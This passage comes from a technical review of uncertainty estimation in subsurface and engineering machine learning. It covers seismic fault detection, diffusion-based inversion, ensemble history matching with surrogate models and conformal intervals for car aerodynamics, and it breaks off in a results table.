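
Researchers test uncertainty methods mainly on artificial seismic surveys, because nobody knows the true position of every fault in a real one. Fault detectors can give fairly accurate probabilities on images like those in their training set, but results get worse when conditions change. Disagreement between networks is also a poor measure of non-uniqueness, where different models of the subsurface fit the same data.

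### Five ways to train a fault detector

Mosser and Zabihi Naeini ran an early systematic comparison, training one design of three-dimensional image-labelling network in five ways. The training images were artificial and showed faults whose slip is largest at the centre and fades to zero at the edge. They prepared 4,000 fault shapes and gave every training image fresh random layers, sound frequencies and noise. One network used the ordinary log loss, and another used a class-balanced loss, which gives the rare fault samples extra weight. The other three methods were an ensemble of three networks, a concrete dropout network and a SWAG network.

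The test set contained 400 other volumes. Mosser and Zabihi Naeini ran the test twice, the second time after replacing 20% of the samples with the volume's maximum amplitude, a type of noise absent from training. In the table, overlap is the number of samples in both the predicted and the true faults, divided by the number in either.

| Method | Calibration error, clean | Overlap, clean | Calibration error, 20% noise | Overlap, 20% noise |
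|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, ordinary loss | 0.0092 | 0.52 | 0.0151 | 0.24 |
| Single network, class-balanced loss | 0.0300 | 0.40 | 0.0642 | 0.18 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.0090 | 0.55 | 0.0148 | 0.33 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.0099 | 0.51 | 0.0155 | 0.29 |
| SWAG | 0.0097 | 0.51 | 0.0155 | 0.26 |

The plain single network was almost as well calibrated as the ensemble, with a calibration error 2% higher in both tests. The ensemble's main advantage was in finding faults under noise, where its overlap was 0.33, against 0.24 for the single network. All the calibration errors look small because most of each volume is background.

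The single network was also the first member of the ensemble. The log penalty of an averaged probability can't exceed the average log penalty of the members. The ensemble scored 0.00285 and its first member 0.00253, so the other two members must have averaged at least 0.00301, which is 19% worse than the first. The three networks differed only in their random starts, yet this gap is larger than the one between the single network and SWAG (0.00274). Mosser and Zabihi Naeini trained each method once, so the ranking of all the methods except the class-balanced one could change if the training were repeated.

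### Why class-balanced scores are too high

Class-balanced training was clearly worse, and a short calculation shows why. If a share β of the samples is background, the usual weights multiply the penalty on fault samples by β and the penalty on background samples by 1 − β. For a spot with a true fault probability *q*, the score that minimises the weighted loss is

$$s = \frac{\beta q}{\beta q + (1-\beta)(1-q)}$$

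With β = 0.97, a spot with a 10% chance of lying on a fault gets a score of 0.78. But the weighting speeds up training. The ordinary networks took about 25,000 of their 77,000 training steps to catch up with the balanced network in overlap.

Many detectors may share this problem, because FaultSeg3D, the 2019 network that Dou and colleagues credit with establishing the practice of training on artificial seismic volumes, used a class-balanced loss. Mosser and Zabihi Naeini suggest correcting such scores afterwards with methods like those of Guo and colleagues. Temperature scaling alone would not be enough, because it divides the network's raw output by a constant, while the weighting adds a constant to that output. Here the added constant is log(0.97/0.03), or 3.48, and an engineer who knows the weights can subtract it.

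### What field surveys can show without true labels

Mosser and Zabihi Naeini also ran the ensemble, dropout and SWAG networks on three real surveys, from the Dutch North Sea, the Norwegian North Sea and the Canning basin off Australia. The Dutch survey, known as F3, contains a salt dome, and the artificial training images had none. An unfamiliar structure should raise the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, since more varied training images would reduce that uncertainty. At the salt dome, the ensemble and SWAG raised both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates, but concrete dropout raised only the aleatoric estimate. A geologist who used dropout's epistemic map to decide which training examples to add would have overlooked the salt dome.

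Such a test can reveal that an estimate fails to respond to an obviously unfamiliar feature, but not whether 70% of the spots with a score of 0.7 lie on faults. On the other two surveys, the ensemble gave higher estimates of epistemic uncertainty than dropout and SWAG did, and Mosser and Zabihi Naeini concluded that dropout and SWAG underestimate it. That conclusion uses the ensemble as the reference, but nothing in the surveys shows that its estimates were right.

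Labels drawn by people would not reliably show whether a network's predicted faults are correct either. In the artificial images, the labels run to the edge of each fault, where the slip is too small to see. A network trained on them may learn to extend faults beyond the visible break. An interpreter who marks only visible faults would count each extension as an error, even where the fault does continue.

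### Two velocities that fit the same data

Two speeds of sound in the rock above a reservoir, 2,200 and 2,600 metres per second, might fit the recordings equally well. If the training examples contain the two cases in equal numbers, a network trained on squared error predicts the average, 2,400, as in the earlier example of 10% and 30% pore space.

Every network in an ensemble is trained on the same objective, so with enough examples they all predict close to 2,400 metres per second, and the spread between their predictions shrinks towards zero. The true velocity is either 2,200 or 2,600, so this average is always wrong by 200 metres per second. If the echo from the reservoir takes two seconds to return, the reservoir lies at a depth of 2,200 or 2,600 metres, but the ensemble predicts 2,400 metres with a narrow error bar.

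Networks that also predict a variance do better. They learn a standard deviation of 200 metres per second, which gives a 95% interval of about 2,010 to 2,790 that contains both velocities. The predicted bell curve still peaks at 2,400, a velocity that never occurs. The method also counts the spread as aleatoric, although a well could resolve it.

Morik, Talarico and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty aware pre-stack seismic inversion using probabilistic neural networks*, estimated underground properties from seismic recordings, using ensembles for epistemic uncertainty and probabilistic layers for aleatoric uncertainty. On two artificial offshore volumes, their method cut the mean squared error by 39% and the expected calibration error by 44% compared with a standard linear Bayesian method, which is a simple baseline. Good calibration for individual values also does not rule out a bell curve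 centred on an impossible velocity.

Separate error bars for each point also don't show how the values at different points are related. Suppose two layers are each 1,000 metres thick and the recordings determine only the total travel time. The upper layer could have a speed of 2,200 metres per second and the lower one 2,600, or the reverse, so each layer gets an interval of 2,200 to 2,600. A model with 2,600 in both layers lies inside both intervals, but its echo from the base would arrive 0.14 seconds too early, which a survey would easily detect.

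### Sampling many earth models

A generative network can produce complete earth models one at a time, some with a velocity of 2,200 and others with 2,600. Most recent work uses *diffusion models*, which are trained to recover clean earth models from copies with random noise added. They generate a new earth model by starting from noise and removing a little at each step.

The network still predicts an average at each step, but the average depends on the noisy value it receives. If the current value is *x* and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best prediction in the two-velocity example is

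$$\hat v = 2400 + 200\tanh\!\left(\frac{200\,(x-2400)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Early on, with σ = 400 and *x* = 2,500, this gives 2,425, which is close to midway between the two velocities. Later, with σ = 100 and the same *x*, it gives 2,593, which is close to the higher one. Small random differences early on therefore send each run towards one velocity or the other. Over many runs, about half should end near each.

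Seismic recordings can enter this process in two ways. In *conditional* diffusion, the network learns from pairs of recordings and earth models and takes the recordings as an extra input. Sampling is then quick, but Taufik and Alkhalifah (2025), in *Diffusion Model-Based Posterior Sampling in Full Waveform Inversion*, point out that models from networks that map recordings directly to geology may look plausible without fitting the observed data. The alternative is to train the network on geology alone and let a physics simulation check the fit. The target is

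$$p(x \mid d) \propto e^{-\Phi(x)}\,p(x)$$

where *x* is an earth model, *d* the recordings, Φ the mismatch between simulated and real recordings, and *p(x)* the learned prior, meaning the diffusion network's distribution over plausible geology.

Taufik and Alkhalifah use the second approach inside *full-waveform inversion*, which adjusts a velocity model until its simulated recordings match the real ones. The network predicts a clean velocity model from the current noisy one. A few inversion steps then adjust that prediction to fit the recordings better, and the program adds noise back before moving to the next, lower noise level. They built their two-dimensional prior from 30,311 patches of published and in-house velocity models.

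The main computational work is solving the wave equation. Taufik and Alkhalifah ran one test on an artificial desert model with 128 sound sources and 300 inversion steps. Simulating every source separately would take 2 × 128 × 300 = 76,800 solutions of the wave equation for each sample. They mixed the sources into four groups, which reduced the number to 2,400 per sample, or 48,000 for the 20 samples they drew. Mixing sources creates spurious patterns in the image, which the learned prior helps to suppress.

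On artificial and real data, they report lower velocity errors and a better fit than a method that moves a group of models together towards the posterior. The other method had no learned prior and simulated sources one by one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion. They also use "calibration" to mean high uncertainty where few sound waves reach, which is a weaker requirement than correct coverage. The spread of the samples also depends on settings. Taufik and Alkhalifah treat the random noise in the inversion steps as a separate adjustable quantity and note that plain optimisation steps would keep the samples close to the most probable model.

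Researchers used the same visual standard before diffusion models became popular. In *A deep-learning based Bayesian approach to seismic imaging and uncertainty quantification*, Siahkoohi, Rizzuti and Herrmann (2020) used an untrained network as the prior and sampled its weights, keeping every 50th of the last 7,000 steps, or 140 samples. The spread of the sampled images was largest at rock boundaries and grew slightly with depth and near faults, where the image is hardest to recover. That pattern is sensible, but it doesn't show that the error bars are the right size, because error bars half the correct size would have the same pattern.

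### How to test a set of samples

The standard test, *simulation-based calibration*, draws an earth model from the prior and simulates its recordings. The sampler then produces, say, 99 models from those recordings, and the analyst ranks the true velocity at some point among the 99 sampled ones. Over many repetitions, the rank histogram should be flat.

Another test suits whole images. The analyst picks a reference model and measures the fraction of samples that lie closer to it than the truth does. Across many test cases, a sound method again gives fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) turns this measurement into a training objective and cites evidence that diffusion models tend to understate uncertainty.

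Both tests average over many cases, so a network that ignored the recordings and drew random geology from the training distribution would pass the rank test. Similarly, a forecaster who always gives a 3% chance of a fault is calibrated if faults occur 3% of the time. Ideally the samples would follow the correct distribution for each recording, but *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* notes that nobody can check this directly, because a data set usually has only one true answer per measurement. Choosing a reference model that depends on the recording makes the second test harder to pass by accident.

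### Priors trained on old seismic images

Rank tests also assume that the prior is right. True earth models are scarce, so many researchers train seismic priors on images that older software produced from real surveys. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (Siahkoohi and Alemohammad, 2026) proves that such priors give wrong error bars for anything the survey cannot measure.

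In every seismic survey, some features of the rock have no effect on the recordings. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad call these the *blind* directions. The old method had to fill them in with a built-in assumption, such as smoothness. If the archive contains random samples from the old method's posterior, a prior trained on it learns from the data in the directions that the survey resolves. It reproduces the old assumption exactly in the blind directions, however many surveys the archive holds. Most archives keep only the single best image per survey, which makes the result worse. The measurable part of each image then determines the blind part, so the ideal prior has zero uncertainty there.

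In the simplest case, with bell curves and a correctly centred assumption, the coverage is

$$C = 2\Phi\!\left(z\,\frac{s_{old}}{s_{true}}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is now the cumulative bell curve, *z* is 1.645 for 90% intervals, and the two *s* terms are the spread that the old method assumed and the true spread. If the old method assumed half the true spread, 90% intervals cover 59%. In the two-velocity example, software that always chose 2,600 would fill its archive with 2,600, and a diffusion model trained on that archive would never produce 2,200.

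More recordings from the same type of survey cannot reveal the error, because two earths that differ only in blind directions produce the same recordings. Simulation-based calibration cannot reveal it either, because its test cases come from the flawed prior. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad prove that no method using only the recordings and the archive can give a finite interval with guaranteed coverage in a blind direction.

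Tests of the theory on seismic imaging and groundwater flow compared a prior trained on single best-estimate images with one trained on true models. In the groundwater problem, the first prior's intervals fell well short of their stated coverage in the blind directions at every level, while the second prior's intervals stayed close to it. In the seismic problem, the shortfall was smaller and appeared only from the middle coverage levels upwards. The seismic survey only weakly constrained the blind directions, whereas the groundwater measurements missed some directions entirely. All the true models were artificial.

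Siahkoohi and Alemohammad offer two remedies. First, a program can identify the blind directions from the survey layout and the physics before anyone trains a network, so an operator can see which error bars depend on the prior alone. Second, conformal prediction can set the width of the error bars using a few true earth models kept out of the archive. In the groundwater test, its coverage held whichever prior they used, although the flawed prior's intervals had to be made much wider. A well log is the obvious source of this ground truth, provided that the logged wells are exchangeable with the new location.

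### A velocity network on unfamiliar geology

*Reliability-calibrated deep residual full-waveform inversion using geometry-invariant physics encoding* (Kumar, Tripathi and Behera, 2026) tests an ensemble on geology unlike its training set. A conventional inversion first produces a velocity map, which six networks of three designs then correct. The networks take maps instead of raw recordings, so their input has the same form however many sources and receivers a survey uses. These maps include the inversion result and a map of how well sound waves reach each point.

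They split their 1,000 artificial models into 600 for training, 100 for tuning, 100 for conformal calibration and 200 for testing. On the test models, the networks cut the typical velocity error from 205 to 128 metres per second, and coverage matched the stated levels almost exactly. Errors were no larger on the three survey layouts left out of training than on the three included in it.

The harder test used Marmousi-2, a detailed artificial model 17 kilometres long that seismic researchers often use as a benchmark. The networks still cut the error from 354 to 304 metres per second, but the 90% intervals contained the true velocity at only 41.5% of points. The ensemble's own uncertainty did not reveal this problem, since its average stayed between 135 and 137 metres per second under every form of corruption that Kumar and colleagues tried.

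They then corrected the intervals without using the true velocities, by testing them against *shots* (single firings of the sound source) that they had kept out of the inversion. They drew 12 velocity models from the predicted distribution, simulated the held-out shots through each, and measured how much of the real recording fell within the simulated range. They repeated this with wider and wider distributions. At first a wider distribution captures more of the recording, but beyond some width the simulated waves no longer line up with the real ones and it captures less. The audit uses the width that captures the most. The table compares this widening with the one that would have given exactly 90% coverage.

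| Condition on Marmousi-2 | Coverage before | Widening chosen | Ideal widening | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 41.5% | 4.0 times | 4.24 times | 88.8% |
| Very strong noise | 41.4% | 8.0 | 4.24 | 97.1% |
| Very weak noise | 41.4% | 3.5 | 4.25 | 85.9% |
| Assumed source frequency 30% too low | 36.8% | 5.0 | 5.25 | 89.2% |
| Source phase wrong by 90 degrees | 38.5% | 4.5 | 4.50 | 90.0% |
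| Only 4 shots in the inversion | 40.3% | 4.5 | 4.21 | 91.2% |

A further test used recordings generated with more complete wave physics than the inversion assumed. The audit raised coverage from 38% to 83%, and its peak was visibly lower than usual, a sign that the assumed physics was wrong. The method needs long sound paths. On sections only 4 kilometres wide, the peak was too flat to locate and the intervals were too wide.

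This is a large improvement, but the evidence for it is limited. The abstract gives a repaired coverage of 89 to 91% across eleven conditions, whereas the results table lists eight audited conditions with a range of 86 to 97%. All eight use the same underground model, so the recording problems vary but the geology does not. The repaired intervals are also wide. In a rough calculation, Kumar and colleagues take the scale of the original error bars as about 150 metres per second. Widening that fourfold in rock at 2,500 metres per second gives an interval of roughly 1,900 to 3,100 metres per second, which contains both velocities from the earlier example.

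The proof by Siahkoohi and Alemohammad points to a further limit. The held-out shots come from the same survey as the others, so they cannot be used to check directions that the whole survey misses. The audit applies the same widening factor everywhere, including places where no shot provides information.

Checking the intervals against well data would be a stronger test. Kumar and colleagues propose using the open Viking Graben dataset, whose well logs would show whether the intervals hold at the boreholes. Their results, like those of Morik and colleagues and of Siahkoohi and Alemohammad, come from tests against artificial ground truth. Even ten independent wells would be informative. If coverage had fallen to 42%, six or fewer of the ten true values would lie inside the 90% intervals about 93% of the time.

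### Mineral prospectivity maps

Metal explorers face a similar problem when they rank places to drill. In mineral prospectivity mapping, a network combines maps of faults, intrusions and soil chemistry to score each place's chance of holding a deposit. Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification of deep learning model for mineral prospectivity mapping*, applied Monte Carlo dropout to gold prospectivity in western Henan, China. They also generated many versions of the input maps, for example by varying how far from a fault they assumed gold could form.

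The input maps contributed more uncertainty than the network did, so Wang and Zuo recommend better data over better networks. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because the range of distances they chose affects the estimate for the maps, and the estimate for the network depends largely on the dropout rate. They measure uncertainty with the mean, variance and entropy of the simulated scores, which don't involve any comparison with deposits found by drilling. They describe areas with high scores and low uncertainty as reliable targets, but showing that they are reliable would require a test on known deposits kept out of training.

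### The probability of a continuous fault

Even well-calibrated scores may not give geologists the information they need. A storage operator may need to know whether a fault runs unbroken across a reservoir, because a gap could let fluid through. Dou and colleagues object that most uncertainty maps give a variance for each *voxel*, or point in the volume, rather than the probability that a fault is continuous. They add that researchers rarely check whether the maps are calibrated.

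Suppose a fault has ten segments and the map gives each a 90% chance of being present. The same map is consistent with different chances that the fault is continuous. If the map comes from ten sampled versions of the geology, nine with the whole fault and one with no fault, the chance is 90%. If each of the ten samples lacks a different segment, the chance is zero. If the segments are independent, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

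To get the right figure, an analyst has to sample whole fault networks and count those in which the fault is continuous. Mosser and Zabihi Naeini did part of this by tracing fault lines separately in three dropout samples. The lines differed enough between samples to affect which parts of a reservoir connect.

Non-uniqueness is also a problem here. Suppose a seismic image fits a single fault equally well in either of two positions. Ordinary training pushes every neural network towards a score of 0.5 at each position. A cut-off below 0.5 then produces two faults and a cut-off above 0.5 produces none, so no cut-off produces the single fault. A generative model that samples complete fault networks could place one fault in each sample. Its continuity estimates would still need checking, and each fault supplies only one outcome for that check, however many voxels it crosses.

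Dou and colleagues consider the most important problem to be that uncertainty about faults is not carried into later steps. Geologists usually settle on one fault map and then estimate rock properties within it. Suppose six of ten sampled fault networks have a continuous fault that limits a store to 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the other four have a gap in the fault that raises the capacity to 10 million. Uncertainty about the rock adds a standard deviation of 1 million tonnes in either case. An analyst who keeps only a map with the continuous fault, the more likely case, reports 4 million with a standard deviation of 1 million. Using all ten networks gives an average of 6.4 million with a standard deviation of 3.1 million, and the estimates fall into two separate groups.

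Dou and colleagues propose sampling fault networks and running a property inversion for each. They write that both parts of such a system now exist, but elsewhere in the review they call inversion with enforced fault constraints an open problem. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Ten fault networks with 20 property samples each would need 200 inversions. At 2,400 wave-equation solutions per inversion, as in Taufik and Alkhalifah's two-dimensional test, that is 480,000 solutions for a single vertical section.

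## How well do they work when a network replaces a physics simulator?

A *surrogate* is a fast learned model that stands in for a slow physics simulator. An engineer runs the simulator a few thousand times on different inputs, such as maps of permeability, and trains a network to reproduce the outputs. True answers are scarce in seismic work, but here the simulator supplies one for any input. It remains uncertain how far the network's outputs are from the simulator's, and how far the simulator's are from reality.

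Many surrogates are neural operators, which turn one field into another. The *Fourier neural operator* breaks a field into waves of different lengths, multiplies the long waves by learned weights and adds the results together, so the same network can run on a coarse or a fine grid. *DeepONet* combines a network that processes the input field with one that processes a location, and returns the output field's value at that location.

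### Why uncertainty studies need a fast model

Sampling a posterior takes far more runs than is practical with most simulators. Di Federico, Teng and Durlofsky (2026), in *Data assimilation for subsurface flow using latent diffusion model parameterization*, studied water displacing oil through buried river channels, in models of 524,288 cells. One simulation took about ten minutes on 16 processor cores. Their Markov chain Monte Carlo run needed about 430,000 evaluations, which would have taken five months with the simulator, even at 20 runs at a time. With a surrogate that takes a thousandth of a second per evaluation, the calculation took about seven hours. Preparing the surrogate took 25 hours for 3,000 simulations and 35 minutes for training.

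The surrogate predicts only the flow rates at nine wells. On 300 unseen models, its average errors were 3.7% for injected water, 4.7% for oil and 6.3% for produced water. A complete uncertainty estimate has to include these errors as well as the uncertainty about the rock.

*Surrogate Model for Geological CO2 Storage* (2023) separates gauge error, error from simulating on a coarse grid, and surrogate error. The grid error is typically much larger than the gauge error and harder to assess. The surrogate error is easier to assess because an analyst can compare the surrogate with the simulator on held-out cases. At the monitoring wells in 500 test cases, the surrogate's pressure error averaged 0.001 MPa, with a standard deviation of 0.289 MPa. Its error in saturation, the share of the pore space that carbon dioxide fills, averaged 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.055.

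An average error near zero can hide a bias that changes over time. In *FlowersBench* (2026), a benchmark for carbon storage surrogates, the network overestimated gas saturation inside the plume by 0.018 after 10 years. The bias changed sign at about 125 years, and after 500 years the network underestimated saturation by 0.017. An analyst who pooled all the dates could wrongly conclude that the surrogate was unbiased.

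### Ensemble data assimilation, step by step

*Data assimilation*, which reservoir engineers call history matching, adjusts a model's unknowns until its predictions agree with measurements. The ensemble version works as follows:

1. Draw several hundred earth models from the prior.
2. Run the simulator on each one and record the values it predicts at the wells.
3. Calculate, across the ensemble, how each unknown varies with each predicted value.
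4. Add random noise to the real measurements, separately for each earth model, and shift the model in proportion to the gap between these and its own predictions.
5. Take the spread of the shifted models as the remaining uncertainty.

The shift for earth model *n* is

$$p_n^{new} = p_n + C_{pd}\,(C_{dd} + C_d)^{-1}\,(d_{obs} + \varepsilon_n - d_n)$$

where *p* stands for the unknowns, *d* for the measurements and *ε* for the added noise. *C_pd* is the covariance between unknowns and predictions, *C_dd* is the covariance among the predictions, and *C_d* is the measurement error variance.

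Suppose the only unknown is the base-10 logarithm of a reservoir's permeability in millidarcies, and the ensemble has a mean of 2 (100 millidarcies) and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each increase of 1 lowers the predicted pressure by 4 MPa, so the predictions have a standard deviation of 2 MPa. Their mean is 24 MPa, and the gauge reads 26 MPa, with an error standard deviation of 0.1 MPa. Then *C_pd* is −1, *C_dd* is 4 and *C_d* is 0.01, so a model's log permeability changes by −1/4.01, or −0.249, for each megapascal of mismatch. The ensemble mean falls from 2 to 1.5 (about 32 millidarcies), and the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.025.

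The *ensemble Kalman filter* applies this update each time new measurements arrive, then runs the models forward to the next measurement date. An *ensemble smoother* runs every model over the whole period and uses all the measurements at once, which avoids stopping and restarting the simulator.

The update assumes that pressure depends linearly on rock properties, which isn't true of real flow. Iterative smoothers therefore take several small steps and rerun the simulator after each. In the version that Di Federico and colleagues used, each step multiplies the measurement error variance by a factor *α*, and the values of 1/*α* add up to 1 so that the data count only once. With 1,000 earth models and ten steps at *α* = 10, the method needed 10,000 simulations and about 80 hours.

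A small ensemble also contains chance correlations, which can make a pressure reading appear to carry information about rock that cannot affect it. The ensemble's spread can then become far too narrow. Di Federico and colleagues tested for this by attaching 27 dummy numbers to each earth model. These numbers had no effect on flow, so any loss of spread in them had to be spurious. They kept 93% of their variance when the permeability of every cell was updated, and 97% with *localisation*, which weakens correlations that could be due to chance.

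### Leaving out the surrogate's error

If a surrogate with the carbon storage study's pressure error of 0.289 MPa replaces the simulator in the permeability example, the total error variance rises from 0.01 to 0.094. The spread after the update should then be 0.076. An analyst who accounts only for the gauge error still gets a spread of 0.025, and the resulting 95% intervals contain the true permeability only about 48% of the time.

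More data can make the problem worse. If the analyst takes 100 readings and the surrogate's error is the same in all of them, the gauge noise averages out but the surrogate's error does not. The stated spread falls to 0.0025, and the coverage of the 95% intervals falls to about 5%. Including the surrogate's error but treating it as independent between readings would raise coverage only to about 16%. The analyst has to enter the links between errors too, which means adding a full covariance matrix:

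$$C_{tot} = C_d + C_{surr}$$

Han, Hamon and Durlofsky (2024), in *Accelerated training of deep learning surrogate models for surface displacement and flow*, built this matrix for a simulated project with four wells that inject 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 30 years. Matching the model to well data and ground movement took 95,213 surrogate evaluations and 10.6 hours. At two hours per simulator run, the same number of runs in sequence would have taken almost 22 years. When they repeated the calculation with *C_surr* set to zero, the posterior distributions were generally narrower, and some became jagged or two-peaked. They tested only one artificial truth, so the comparison shows how *C_surr* affects the width of the posteriors but cannot measure their coverage.

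*Accounting for model errors in iterative ensemble smoothers* (2018) criticised all earlier history matching with these smoothers for neglecting significant model errors. It proposes treating the model error as additional unknowns. Part of each mismatch is then attributed to that error instead of the rock, so the rock parameters change less. In the permeability example, the average model would move by 0.489 instead of 0.499.

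Analysts estimate the matrix from test models spread over the whole prior, so it reflects the surrogate's average error, which may differ from its error near the edge of the prior. In one of the tests by Di Federico and colleagues, the true share of mud in the rock was 0.85, near the top of a prior range of 0.72 to 0.87. *Neural network surrogates with uncertainty quantification for inverse problems* (2026) reports that networks tend to be overconfident, particularly at points outside their training set. It addresses this with a last-layer Laplace approximation, which lets the stated error vary with the input.

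### When the smoother's intervals are too wide

Smoothers can also overstate uncertainty. When Di Federico and colleagues updated the permeability of every cell directly, the range of predicted well rates shrank to 12% of its original width, but many channels came out smeared or broken. They then used a diffusion network that represents each earth model by 1,024 numbers and turns any set of them into realistic channels. Updating those numbers kept the channels intact, but the range shrank only to 31% and the average misfit to the well data rose from 33 to 90 barrels a day.

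With the surrogate, Di Federico and colleagues could run two kinds of Monte Carlo sampling on the same 1,024 numbers. Both gave similar answers, with posterior standard deviations about half the smoother's. The true channel direction was 45 degrees; the smoother gave 49.6 ± 6.0 degrees and Markov chain Monte Carlo gave 44.6 ± 3.5. The researchers point out that engineers usually worry about ensemble collapse, so engineers may mistake an overly wide range for good performance. The study's three artificial truths are too few to measure any method's coverage.

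### Wang and colleagues on a synthetic aquifer

In *Total uncertainty quantification in inverse solutions with deep learning surrogate models*, Wang, McCreight and colleagues (2026) developed an approximate Bayesian method that accounts for errors in the observations, the flow equation and the surrogate. They compared it with an iterative ensemble smoother and with deep ensembling. The details and figures below come from a preprint of the same study, *Total Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse PDE Solutions* (Wang and Tartakovsky, 2024).

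The unknown is a map of hydraulic conductivity, which measures how easily water moves through the ground. The method represents this map as a weighted sum of 150 fixed patterns, and the water level over space and time as a weighted sum of 90 others. A network then only has to predict the 90 weights from the 150.

Wang and Tartakovsky approximate the average over all possible network weights by training 100 networks, each with different random noise added to its training targets. For each network *i*, they then solve a separate fitting problem:

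$$\xi^{(i)} = \arg\min_{\xi}\left[\frac{\lVert \hat u(\xi;\theta_i) - u_{obs} - \alpha_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lVert \xi - \beta_i \rVert^2}{2}\right]$$

*ξ* contains the 150 weights of the map, *θᵢ* contains the network's weights, and *u_obs* contains the measured water levels. The random vector *αᵢ* has variance *σ²*, which combines measurement and equation error, and *βᵢ* is a random draw from the prior. Each solution is one sample from the posterior.

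An example with one unknown shows why the noise matters. Suppose the unknown has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and we measure it as 1 with an error variance of 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. The randomised fit gives *ξ* = (1 + *α* + *β*)/2, which has the same mean and variance. Deep ensembling also fits once per network, but without *α* and *β*, so every accurate network returns about 0.5 and the spread is close to zero. That spread measures disagreement between surrogates and leaves out the noise in the data and the non-uniqueness of the problem.

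The randomised fit is exact only for linear problems. A rejection step could correct the bias in nonlinear problems, but Wang and Tartakovsky skipped it because earlier studies had found that it rejects very few samples.

Their test problem was the Freyberg aquifer, a synthetic case with a river and pumping wells. They generated one true conductivity map, simulated its water levels with the groundwater simulator MODFLOW 6, and took noisy readings at 13 locations and 25 dates. They used no direct measurements of conductivity. They trained the networks on 5,000 simulations and gave the smoother the same number of simulator runs. The table shows the share of true values inside each method's intervals.

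| Quantity | Noise in readings (standard deviation) | Deep ensemble | Randomised method | Iterative ensemble smoother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity | 0.01 | 43.3% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Conductivity | 0.1 | 25.8% | 89.9% | 92.2% |
| Water level, same conditions | 0.01 | 28.6% | 98.8% | 93.5% |
| Water level, same conditions | 0.1 | 31.4% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Water level, 50% more pumping and 40% less recharge | 0.01 | 23.4% | 96.5% | 94.3% |
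| Water level, 50% more pumping and 40% less recharge | 0.1 | 27.3% | 98.5% | 96.0% |

The deep ensemble's conductivity map was about as accurate as the other two methods' maps. At the lower noise level, its error was 0.136, against 0.132 for the randomised method and 0.149 for the smoother. But its variances were about ten times smaller, so its standard deviations were about a third as large. If the other two methods had the right spread, 95% intervals a third as wide would cover about 46% of the true values, close to the 43% in the first row.

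The randomised method and the smoother performed similarly with 5,000 simulations. With only 100, the randomised method's water-level intervals covered two to three times as many true values as the smoother's. When new readings arrive, an analyst can also reuse the trained surrogate to repeat the fitting without running the simulator, whereas the smoother needs new simulations.

The surrogate's standard deviation at the measurement points averaged about 0.023, more than twice the lower noise level. Ignoring it would understate the combined error by a factor of 2.5 at that noise level but by only about 3% at the higher one, so including the surrogate's error matters most when the gauges are precise.

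Three features weaken the evidence. The preprint does not state the nominal level of the intervals. If it was 95%, the randomised method's conductivity intervals were too narrow and most of its water-level intervals too wide. The conductivity coverage comes from 706 neighbouring cells of one aquifer, whose outcomes are far from independent. The test also assumed that the flow equation was exact, so it did not test the part of the method that accounts for equation error. A companion study, *Karhunen-Loève deep learning method* (Wang, Zong and colleagues, 2025), found that this type of surrogate predicted water levels better than a Fourier neural operator and a DeepONet.

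### Few subsurface studies measure coverage

*Fourier Neural Operator based surrogates for CO2 storage in realistic geologies* (2025) trained several versions of a network with slightly different designs but similar accuracy. The spread of their predictions for how far the CO2 plume would migrate correlated strongly with the error, so an engineer could use the spread to pick out doubtful cases and run the physics simulator on them. The correlation shows that the spread ranks cases well, but not that it matches the size of the error.

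*Recurrent Transformer U-Net Surrogate for Flow Modeling and Data Assimilation* (2025) covers faults that may leak, the type of structure that caused doubt at In Salah. In one test, the artificial truth had substantial leakage into two higher aquifers, which none of the representative prior models showed. Even partial monitoring data, from pressure alone, narrowed the predicted ranges, and pressure and saturation data together narrowed them most. Leaving out the surrogate's error also narrows the ranges, so a narrow range is not evidence of a correct one.

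Coverage results come mainly from simplified problems, such as the porous-rock test by Stent and Boullé. *Bayesian Inverse Generative Neural Operator*, a Delft University of Technology thesis, tested a method that samples the posterior for unknown fields. The method's 95% intervals covered 93% to 100% of true values on four benchmarks, including porous flow, for cases like those in training. Coverage tests of surrogates for geothermal reservoirs appear to be even rarer. The 2026 review *Harnessing AI for Inverse Partial Differential Equation Problems* calls uncertainty quantification for such methods "far from mature".

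### Conformal intervals for car aerodynamics

Car designers use airflow simulations to estimate drag and the forces on each part of the body. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (Jia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds conformal intervals to the predictions of a neural network that replaces these simulations. The study used DrivAerML, a public set of detailed simulations of variations on one reference car, with 400 cars for training and calibration and 50 for the final test. The target coverage was 90% for all intervals.

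To avoid giving up training data for calibration, they divided the 400 cars into groups, trained a network on all but one group and measured its errors on the group left out. They repeated this for every group, pooled the errors and trained a final network on all 400 cars. Because the final network was trained on the calibration cars, the split conformal guarantee does not strictly apply, and the evidence for coverage has to come from the test results.

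For drag, Jia and colleagues used conformalised quantile regression and widened each end of the interval separately. Before calibration, the intervals contained the true drag coefficient for 84% of the test cars. Afterwards they contained it for 94% (47 of 50), which is within sampling error of 90%. The average width was 0.0227, or about 8% of a typical drag coefficient in this set. The researchers also drew 200 cars at random for calibration and 200 others for evaluation, and repeated this 500 times. Coverage averaged 89.9% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, close to the 3.0 expected by chance with samples of that size.

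They calibrated the surface predictions in three ways. The first gives every point on the car an interval of the same width. The second multiplies a learned estimate of the error at each point by a factor set using all points on all cars. The third uses the same estimate but gives each car a single score, the 90th percentile of its scaled errors. The table shows the results for surface pressure, with interval widths in the study's units.

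| Calibration | Points covered | Mean width | Cars with fewer than 90% of points covered | Coverage on the 5th-percentile car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width everywhere | 92.9% | 0.0501 | 2 of 50 | 90.7% |
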